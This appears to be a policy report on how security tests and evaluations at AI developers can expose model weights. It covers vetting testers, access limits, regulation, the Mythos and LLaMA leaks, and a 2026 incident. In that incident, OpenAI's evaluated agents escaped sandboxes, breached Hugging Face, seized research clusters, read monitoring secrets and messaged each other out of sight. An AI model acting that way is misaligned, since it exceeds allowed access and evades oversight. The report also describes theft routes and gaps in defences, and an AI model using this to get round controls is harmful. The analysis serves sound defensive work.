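# How security tests of AI developers can expose model weights

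## What a security test is, and how it can put model weights at risk

A security test is an authorised attack on an organisation's defences. Companies that build advanced AI models commission these tests, and sometimes let in government testers, to learn whether an intruder could steal the model weights, the files that make the models work. The testers use an intruder's methods. When they succeed, they have working credentials inside the network and can reach the weights, so the test can also create an opportunity for the theft it was meant to prevent.

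### Model weights and where they sit

These files hold a model's weights. California's law on the most advanced models, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model transforms inputs into outputs.

Weights are worth stealing because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate it used, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Those prices are old, but they show how much a thief saves by paying only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into,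 and RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which gives some protection because an unauthorised copy is easier to notice. Even so, two terabytes can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second line in about four and a half hours.

A developer can cancel a password or patch a server, but it cannot delete or disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, and every duplicate works as well as the original. Nor can it monitor the people who run the copy or ban their accounts, as it can with ordinary users. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a 2023 leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Meta gave LLaMA, then a new language model, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights,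 ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A developer keeps the same weights in many places. During training, the computing cluster regularly saves snapshots of the unfinished model to storage, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load finished models onto other machines to study and modify them. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, hold the weights in memory, often in several data centres at once. Backups add more copies, and some outside organisations run a model on their own premises. RAND warns that a developer can guard the main store well and still lose the weights from a less secure copy. It recommends confining all copies to a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, which it considers a prerequisite for many other protections.

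Encryption protects weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls an inference server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by having the processor shield a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. In 2024, RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was the right next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

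### From contract to final report

Security firms sell two main kinds of test. In a penetration test, the testers look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems, and the developer's security staff usually know about the test. In a red-team exercise, the testers imitate a particular attacker with a particular goal, such as a criminal group that wants to steal the weights. The security staff usually don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack.

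Most red-team exercises begin with the developer and the testing firm signing a contract and agreeing on rules of engagement. These rules specify which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use, what data they may open, copy or keep, and whom they must call if something breaks. Without permission, the testers' actions would be crimes in most countries, so the agreement protects them too. Inside the developer, a control team of a few people knows about the exercise, supervises it and can stop it. The defenders, who watch the network for intruders, carry on as normal.

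The testers then collect information about the company's staff, suppliers and exposed systems, and look for a way in, such as a phishing email, an unpatched server, or a password that an engineer left in public code. To save weeks, the control team often gives them a starting point, such as an ordinary employee's laptop and account, on the assumption that some attacker would eventually obtain one. From there they gather more credentials, raise their privileges and move from machine to machine. Along the way they plant software, which they direct from a command-and-control server that the testing firm usually runs itself. If they reach a system that holds weights, they have to show the control team proof of access.

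The testers then stop, remove what they installed and write a report. The report describes the path they took, the evidence for each step, which alarms went off and which failed to, and the fixes they recommend. Testers and defenders often review the attack together afterwards, and the developer may pay for a second test after making the fixes.

Whenever the defenders spot an intruder during the test, the control team must find out whether it is the tester. A real attacker may be active at the same time, and would benefit if everyone assumed the alarm was part of the test.

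### Four routes from a test to a theft

RAND lists 38 ways attackers might get at model weights. Several entries describe conditions that a security test can create, although security tests are not themselves on the list.

Testers have real access, which puts them among RAND's "vendors with access to information". A dishonest tester could misuse that access, and a criminal who breaks into the testing firm could gain it too.

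Testers may also copy weights to prove that they could, or gather them in one place as a thief would before moving them out. Either act creates another copy, probably in a less secure place than the original. RAND's list has a separate entry for such copies.

Accounts, keys, planted software or loosened settings may stay behind after the test ends, and anyone who finds them starts with the access the testers had gained. Attackers would know how to use the tools, since RAND points out that criminals also regularly use Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits made for penetration testing.

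Finally, the testing firm keeps its report, screenshots and logs, which describe a proven route to the weights and may contain passwords that still work.

Access and copies are mostly a danger during the test, while a control team is watching, but leftover tools and stored evidence can cause harm months or years later, when nobody is monitoring them.

### Model evaluations also let outsiders in

A model evaluation examines what a model can or will do: whether it could help someone build a weapon, say, or whether its refusals hold up under pressure. People in the field often call this work red-teaming as well, which causes confusion, since an evaluator who attacks a model's refusals is not attacking the company's network. (In cyber evaluations the model does the hacking, and in 2026 some models under test reached real companies' systems.)

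Hurel and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each token, and may include permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. An evaluator with black-box access doesn't need access to the weights, but a security tester may start with even less access and, if they succeed, end up able to reach the whole weights file.

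Two of the risks described in the paper apply directly to security tests: theft of an outsider's credentials, and access that outlasts its authorised period. The evidence for them comes mostly from elsewhere. In August 2025, for example, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift chatbot, an add-on that Salesforce customers trusted, and had used them to extract large volumes of company data. The mechanism is therefore well established, but how often it occurs among people who test AI developers is unknown. The paper, which is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and was supported by Google, gives no estimate.

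### Why developers test anyway

The basic case for security testing is that organisations that spend heavily on security still suffer serious breaches, and penetration testers regularly find flaws that a system's owners missed. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. External testing starts at the second level and becomes more intrusive at higher levels.

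| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Tests that RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Mandatory external reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; an elite external red team |
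| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Red-teaming of the interfaces to the weights; automated and manual attempts to extract them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

A developer would learn the most from the tests that bring testers closest to its model weights. At SL3, RAND calls for the external team to see designs and source code, receive expanded access and test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers manually try to extract the weights.

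RAND offered these benchmarks for calibration and said they were not a complete standard. They rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024.

### What the rules now ask for

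The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the clearest request for security tests. Developers who sign it promise "frequent red-teaming" of their network and physical access controls, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and regular independent security reviews where their own expertise falls short. These promises are soft, because each is qualified by "as appropriate" and a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Signatories also give any available reports from external security reviewers to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, as far as confidentiality permits.

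The Code sets stricter conditions for external model evaluators than for security testers. Evaluators must have information-security protocols in place and agree to protect confidential information. The clause on security reviews and red-teaming has no such requirement. A separate clause calls for background checks on contractors who "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, a description that fits a competent security tester well.

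Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is voluntary. Developers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

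American state law focuses more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. These provisions require a developer to explain its practices, but not to hire anyone to attack its systems.

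In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A compliance audit differs from a security test in that an auditor can do much of the work from documents and interviews, without accessing the network. But if a developer's published framework promises red-team exercises, an annual audit may make the developer more likely to carry them out. The audit also gives another group of outsiders knowledge of the defences, though the Illinois act sets rules on auditors' access and on retention of the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's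 *IL SB0315* (2026).

Some developers' own policies have gone further than the statutes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company policies, including the one Anthropic then had. That policy's ASL-3 security standard recommended, among other methods, periodic, broadly scoped, independent testing by reputable red-teamers. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so this is evidence of what a leading developer thought sensible in 2025 rather than of a current commitment. The institute found no public safety framework for at least one other company in the comparison.

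### What the public record shows

No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights through a security test appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence of safety, because a theft could easily have stayed hidden. Hurel and colleagues say that disclosure of incidents involving the most advanced models is limited and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them publicly, whether they are found in real use or in testing. Testing contracts usually bind both sides to secrecy. The victim may also be unaware of the theft. National security experts told RAND that, of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states, the great majority had never become public.

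Reporting rules will add little to what the public knows about such incidents. Under California's SB 53, theft of weights counts in its own right as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the reports that developers file are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including exfiltration of its weights, to regulators within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The Code does not require them to publish the report.

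The closest documented cases involve outsiders who were not security testers. LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with researchers. Business Insider found that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning work open to anyone who had the link or came across it. There is no sign that anyone misused the folder, and Hurel and colleagues mention no weights among its contents. In both cases, sensitive material got out after a developer brought outsiders into its work, as developers also do for a security test.

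## Choosing testers and limiting the access they are given

A developer that hires security testers chooses what access they start with but has much less control over what access they gain, because the test is meant to show how far they can get. It therefore has to choose testers and set limits on them assuming that they will succeed.

### What testers receive and what they can gain

The control team may give red-team testers network exceptions as well as a starting account and laptop. For example, it may set the mail filter to let the testers' phishing emails through, or the firewall to accept connections from their addresses. These exceptions save the testers from spending weeks on a filter that the developer doesn't want tested, but anyone else who can operate from the same addresses can use them too. In the more demanding tests that RAND recommends, the testers also receive source code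 and design documents. The documents can show where the weights are stored, which programs may read them and who administers those programs.

Testers who succeed gain far more than the access they were given. Company networks tend to contain passwords saved in scripts, tokens that keep a user logged in without a password, and keys that one program uses to call another. Testers who obtain an administrator's account can create new accounts or change who may read a storage system. Those who take over an inference server may be able to read the weights from its memory. Testers also learn which of their actions nobody noticed, and a thief could use that knowledge until the developer closes the gaps.

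The developer can keep a complete list of what it gave the testers. It relies largely on their notes to know what else they obtained during the test, at least until it has checked those notes against its logs.

### How the access could reach a thief

A dishonest tester could copy the weights during the test, leave a flaw out of the report in order to sell it, or keep a password that still works. The test would help hide this, because the control team expects the tester to behave like an intruder. No such case at an AI developer appears to be publicly known, but prosecutors have accused an employee of abusing inside access. In 2025, the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to a RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues. The material allegedly described the hardware and software behind Google's data centres for training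 AI. Testers who receive design documents may hold similar information.

Even honest testers can have their passwords stolen. They are attractive targets for phishing because one laptop may hold logins for several clients, and a thief who uses a tester's account during a test will look like the tester. Hurel and colleagues count leaked, badly protected and improperly shared credentials among the risks of giving evaluators access. Sharing an account causes trouble even without a thief, because the developer can't tell which tester did what.

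An intruder who breaks into the testing firm may be able to reach the developer's systems without a password. The software that testers plant on the developer's machines runs any command sent from the command-and-control server, so whoever controls that server also controls the software. If the firm runs the server on its own premises, then for a few weeks the developer's most sensitive systems are only as secure as the firm's.

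Criminals already attack companies that serve several AI developers at once. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how one group broke into Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. The group got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Mercor also handled data from AI companies, and Meta paused its contracts with the firm. Mercor was not a security-testing company, but information from the breach reportedly helped other people reach a restricted Anthropic model.

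### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organisations so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The report relied on documents, one person who asked not to be named, and screenshots and a live demonstration from the group.

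One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's credentials to get in, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They found the model by guessing its web address, using details from the Mercor breach and their knowledge of how Anthropic named the addresses of earlier models.

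Accounts differ on how much the contractor's employee did. Tom's Hardware reports that the employee broke into the model's protected environment and then let others in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* states only that the employee appears to have helped, at least in part. All these articles draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear whether the employee deliberately abused the access or was careless with it.

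The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. It still had access on 23 April, when *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised the case in Fortune. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

None of these reports describes a theft of weights. The group had black-box access, meaning it could send the model prompts and read its answers. Anthropic could end that access by cancelling credentials or moving the model, but neither step would have helped if someone had copied the weights. The case is still useful evidence about testers because the group reportedly got in through an evaluation contractor's login.

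The incident also shows which protections were missing. The address was apparently one of the few things that kept someone with the contractor's login from using the model, and outsiders could guess it. If the contractor had no need for Mythos, restricting each account to a list of permitted models would have been more effective. Better monitoring might also have helped. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which leaves open whether its own staff had noticed anything in the preceding two weeks.

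David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model. His guess is reasonable and supports keeping the number of users small. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor rather than one of those partners, so a shorter list of partners would probably not have prevented it.

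### The LLaMA leak

Meta took a greater risk with LLaMA in February 2023, because it gave approved researchers the weights themselves. Its approval process controlled who received a copy but not what they did with it. The weights leaked, and US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it. Hurel and colleagues quote their complaint that Meta had not restricted access to the underlying data, software and model.

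Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure, caused by a mixture of human and technical errors and weak protections. That describes Meta's part in it, but somebody with a copy presumably chose to share it on BitTorrent. When many people have copies, one person who shares theirs, or one badly secured computer, is enough to make the weights permanently public.

In both cases the developer had approved the outsiders, but Meta could not take its model back. The harm from choosing a bad tester therefore depends heavily on whether the tester ever holds a copy of the weights. A firm with an excellent reputation that keeps the weights on its own server is a greater danger than a mediocre firm that has never had them.

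### What RUSI proposes for outside evaluators

The framework that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 is the fullest public attempt to match kinds of access with risks and protections. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, which risks each kind of access brings, and how to reduce them. The participants included engineers, evaluators, red-teamers, and policy specialists from AI companies, government, and civil society. Members of the group and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026.

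The framework covers evaluations by companies and independent researchers of closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. It leaves out government regulators and law enforcement, so it is of limited use for deciding how to handle state testers. Because it concerns model evaluation rather than attacks on a developer's network, some of its advice needs adjusting for security tests.

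Its three access levels, AL1 to AL3, correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A level is a rough label, since two evaluators at AL3 may do quite different things, so the authors also distinguish seven kinds of access. For each kind they rate its contribution to various harms. "High" means that the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps appreciably, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings most relevant to the theft of weights:

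| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access that outlasts its period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the weights and other internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

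Reading the weights is rated high risk for theft because an evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's login, can take them directly. It is also rated high for accidental exposure because one badly configured cloud folder could make the file public. Even querying the model is rated medium for theft because an attacker can train an imitation on its answers. This technique, called distillation, does not give the attacker the original weights.

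Infrastructure access scores high in the last two columns. Logins to the machines that run models are valuable to an attacker, and the authors consider this access the hardest to detect and revoke. Its medium rating for theft is based on side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secret data from indirect signs such as timing or power use. That rating looks too low for a security test, since a tester who fully controls an inference server may not need indirect signs.

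The blank in the table is also odd, because an account that can still read weights after an evaluation has ended is an obvious danger. The authors call their ratings indicative and open to revision. They drew on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are theoretical. They want evaluators and developers to collect data on which threats materialise and which protections work. Until those data exist, the ratings are best treated as a checklist rather than as measurements.

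They observe that access that seems harmless can be a first step towards something worse, which applies particularly well to security tests. A successful red-team tester may start with less access than the top row of the table describes and end with the access in the bottom row, so the developer should base its precautions on the access the tester could end up with.

The framework suggests technical, procedural and contractual protections. Those against theft include secure environments from which nobody can export data, recorded sessions that someone reviews, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Those against stolen credentials include physical security keys, the minimum necessary permissions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The framework makes the developer responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides jointly responsible for most of the others.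 This division makes sense because only the developer can build an environment that keeps the weights in, but it also means that a developer can't make security solely its contractor's responsibility by signing a strict agreement.

All of these protections depend on the developer having granted the access deliberately. Security testers often gain access that the rules of engagement permit but nobody set up for them, such as through an engineer's stolen password. The developer has put no expiry date on that password and may not know the testers have it.

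### What vetting can check

Background checks can confirm that testers are who they claim to be, have worked where they say and have no relevant convictions. The European Commission's code calls for these checks on contractors who might reasonably obtain unreleased weights, and Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening evaluators' staff.

The RUSI framework also calls for a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's own security before the evaluator receives access. For a testing firm, this could cover how it protects its laptops, where it keeps clients' data, and who can log in to its command-and-control servers. This check is the most likely to reveal that a criminal could reach the developer through the firm, and background checks on individual testers cannot replace it.

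OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, is narrower. It vets cybersecurity researchers before letting them use models that are more willing to help with hacking tasks. Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers only cybersecurity work. Passing the vetting shows that someone can be trusted with a model's abilities, which is a lower bar than being trusted with access that could expose its weights.

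Developers need to check testers' skill separately from their background. An unskilled tester with a clean record could crash a server, leave a storage folder open or upload a file of passwords to the wrong place. A developer can ask which testers will do the work and what they have tested before, because a firm may owe its reputation to people who are busy with another client.

Someone who passes a background check can still fall into debt, come under pressure from a foreign government or get curious. The members of the Mythos group reportedly described their motive as curiosity, which would not appear in a criminal record. Checks on the named testers may also miss others connected to the firm, such as the administrator of its servers, a subcontractor who builds its phishing pages, or a former employee whose account still works. Background checks also don't stop someone who has stolen an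 honest tester's password.

### When several laboratories share one firm

Few organisations have much experience of testing leading AI models, so developers tend to use the same ones. Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, has published a case study on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was also Anthropic's partner in three evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. (When a fourth such evaluation came to light, the same partner turned out to have built that one too, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported.)

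When several developers share a testing firm, the firm learns which mistakes are common and can afford better security of its own than a firm with one occasional customer. But anyone who breaks into the shared firm may find routes into several developers at once. A flaw in the firm's usual set-up can also recur from client to client, because the firm has good reason to reuse what it has built.

A developer can ask the firm to keep each client's work on separate machines, with separate encryption keys and, where staffing allows, separate people. It can also demand prompt warning of any breach. Hurel and colleagues include breach notification among their suggested contract terms. But if the firm discovers an intruder while working for one developer, a secrecy clause in that developer's contract may forbid it to tell its other clients. Each contract therefore needs an exception that lets the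 firm warn them, even if it has to leave out names and details.

Changing firms regularly would bring in testers with different habits, who might find flaws that their predecessors missed. It would also mean that more outsiders learn how the developer protects its weights. That risk is smaller when the developer has good controls on what testers can take away, so a developer whose reports and passwords routinely end up on testers' laptops would do better to fix that before changing firms.

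### Four limits on access

The developer should approve each tester by name and give each one a separate account that requires a physical security key to log in. These requirements make accounts harder to share and give the logs some value as evidence. Each account should give access only to the systems the tester needs at the start. In the Mythos case, if the contractor's account had required a physical key at every login, the others in the forum would have needed the employee's continuing help to use it.

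**Expiring credentials.** The developer can set accounts to stop working on the last day of the test, or to expire every day unless the control team renews them. Nobody then has to remember to close an account. Hurel and colleagues include automatic expiry among their technical measures. Short lifetimes also make a password less valuable if it is stolen without anyone noticing. However, expiry works only for credentials that the developer issued. The testers must declare any others they found or created so that the developer can revoke them separately.

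**Supervised sessions.** A recording of everything a tester does can settle later disputes about whether a file left the network. To stop a file from leaving, a member of the control team has to watch live and be able to cut the connection. Few developers could spare a skilled person to do this throughout an exercise that lasts weeks. A workable compromise is to record everything and watch live once the testers are close to the weights.

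**Developer-owned machines.** The testers can work from the developer's laptops or remote desktops, with copying to outside machines disabled. The developer can also host the command-and-control server in its own account. The passwords, screenshots and internal documents that the testers collect then stay on systems the developer can inspect and wipe. This arrangement protects better than the other three against a break-in at the testing firm, because an intruder would find less to steal there.

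Having testers work on machines supplied by the developer has drawbacks. Testing firms write their own attack tools and may not want a client to examine them. The developer's IT staff might notice unexplained machines and work out that a test is under way, so the control team may need to set them up outside the usual purchasing system. The machines also need strong protection because they hold everything the testers have captured. The developer can also read the testers' notes as they write them, which could matter if the notes are unflattering.

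### Do limits spoil the test?

Testers can fairly object that these limits make a test less realistic, since real thieves do not work under supervision or hand in their passwords. If the control team has to approve every step, the attack slows down, and defenders who would have missed it may have time to respond. A ban on certain tools or systems may steer testers away from the route a thief would choose, and the developer could then get a good report on an attack that nobody would carry out.

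Hurel and colleagues accept that restricted access can reduce evaluators' ability to find risks and judge safeguards. They cite work by Stephen Casper and others which argues that people who see only a model's inputs and outputs may misidentify why it behaves as it does. They also cite a British government paper of September 2025, which found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because developers worry about security and commercial secrets. Restricting access can therefore make a test shallow whether the developer is genuinely cautious or using security as an excuse.

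The objection applies more strongly to some limits than to others. Recording the tester's screen does not change what the defenders see, and neither does using a command-and-control server that the developer secretly owns, provided the control team sets it up discreetly. An expiry date on the starting account matters only if the simulated attacker would have needed longer. But putting certain servers off limits, or ordering testers to stop before they reach the weights, changes the attack itself.

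Developers should therefore prefer to limit where captured data can go rather than what testers may try. If they must forbid a step, perhaps because it could crash a service that customers rely on, the final report should record that nobody tested it. Otherwise readers may take the lack of a finding as evidence that the system is secure. The developer can often test the forbidden step separately, on a copy of the system or with the control team watching.

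Hurel and colleagues similarly aim to limit the "attack surface" without limiting the "evaluation surface". They ask evaluators to request only the access their work requires, and developers to build environments that make it hard to take out more than that. When an evaluator has a fixed list of questions, both sides can agree on the necessary access in advance. Red-team testers can't predict which systems they will need, so any limits on their access have to come with a quick way to ask for more. Having a control-team member reachable by phone at night may do as much to keep the test realistic as a contract that grants broad access.

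### Evaluators who work inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding evaluators inside the company could make some of these limits easier to apply. They can use the company's machines and network, so sensitive documents don't have to go to another organisation's servers. The company can check their identity in person and confine the most sensitive work to a particular room. Embedded evaluators also have time to learn how the company really works, unlike a visiting team on a two-week contract.

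Long postings also create risks, because colleagues start to treat an evaluator who stays for a year like an employee. They stop asking why the evaluator needs a file, and permissions from finished projects accumulate. Hurel and colleagues base their controls on time-bound access, which is hard to apply to a posting with no end date. The company can get most of the benefit by tying each permission to a project and making the evaluator reapply when the next project begins. It should also include embedded evaluators when it tests what a malicious insider could do, since a thief might target their accounts for the same reasons as an employee's.

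Requiring evaluators to write only on the company's laptops can make them less independent, because they may hesitate to record criticism there. They need a channel to their own organisation that the company can't read or block, but someone could also use that channel to leak secrets. Reports consist of text and a few charts, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a strict cap on how much data the channel can carry would leave room for candid criticism while allowing very little of the weights to be stolen. The cap would not stop an evaluator from sending out a password or a description of the defences, so the company would still have to trust evaluators with those.

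## Cyber tests in which AI models reached real systems

The tests described so far used human testers, but in a cyber evaluation the AI model is the attacker. In 2026, models from four laboratories broke into real companies' systems during these evaluations. In one case, the models also took over part of the developer's research network, even though cyber evaluations are not meant to test the developer's own defences.

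### Why laboratories weaken a model's refusals

Before releasing a model, developers reduce its protections for some tests to find out the most it could do to help a criminal. A released model refuses many hacking requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others. If both stayed on during a test, developers would learn more about the refusals than about the model's abilities. Developers need to know those abilities because criminals sometimes get round refusals, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers.

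These tests don't all remove the same safeguards. In its first statement about the July incident, OpenAI (2026) described models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which it had also run without its usual classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training.

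During such a test, the model works as an agent. Software runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and lets it continue, sometimes for days. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The weights normally stay on separate inference servers, so an agent that escapes its sandbox does not take its weights with it.

But the sandbox may be close to important systems. Developers often test unreleased models in the same environment as their other research, and an agent needs some connections to do its work. OpenAI's agents, for instance, fetched software packages from a service the company hosted in its research environment. A control team creates a similar situation on purpose when it gives human testers an employee's laptop. In a model evaluation, however, the developer relies on the sandbox to keep the attacking model out of its network.

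### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A research model caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have no solution.

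OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the fullest account. The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. They reached the internet and found login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They used the credentials and further flaws to break into the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

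The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together). They went from one worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories, where outsiders could have found it. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain.

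The agents also attacked OpenAI. They had gained administrator control of the package service in late June. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents had control again by 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model became administrators of a research cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes, with the help of a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. They read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials) from a cloud storage service, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. They also changed network settings, which may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

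OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages in the package service and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When the package service crashed on 4 July, responders found that it had been compromised and took it offline. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

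Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the following day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere only after a new alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped to connect the two investigations. OpenAI therefore did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

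The response on 19 July was faster, but still slow compared with how quickly someone could steal weights. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. At one gigabit per second, copying two terabytes takes less time than that.

### Could the agents reach model weights?

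OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the agents read, copied or could have reached any model weights. It mentions weights only when describing how it contained the incident. By 23 July it had stopped work on the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. It also moved saved versions of those models to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys.

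These steps could have been a precaution against stolen credentials. They could equally have been meant to stop OpenAI's own staff from running a dangerous model, which fits well with the company's July statement that it had restricted the model "from research access". In August, OpenAI listed "further controlling access to model weights" among its new safeguards, but it was responding to both the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. None of this shows that the agents had found a way to reach the weights.

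Their access was still alarming, because a human red team with administrator rights on a research cluster and hundreds of fresh credentials would be well placed to start looking for weights. Whether it would find any depends on how OpenAI had separated its systems, which the company has not described in enough detail for an outsider to judge. OpenAI's assurance that the incident did not affect customer data or products does not cover weights.

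The largest stolen file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, which is slightly reassuring because the weights of a leading model would take up more than a thousand times as much. But OpenAI does not mention any limit on outgoing data that would have stopped a larger transfer. It has since said it is adding detection based on the volume of data leaving its research clusters.

No independent investigator has publicly settled the question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, but their remit did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate "key findings", but did not specify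 whether these included anything about weights.

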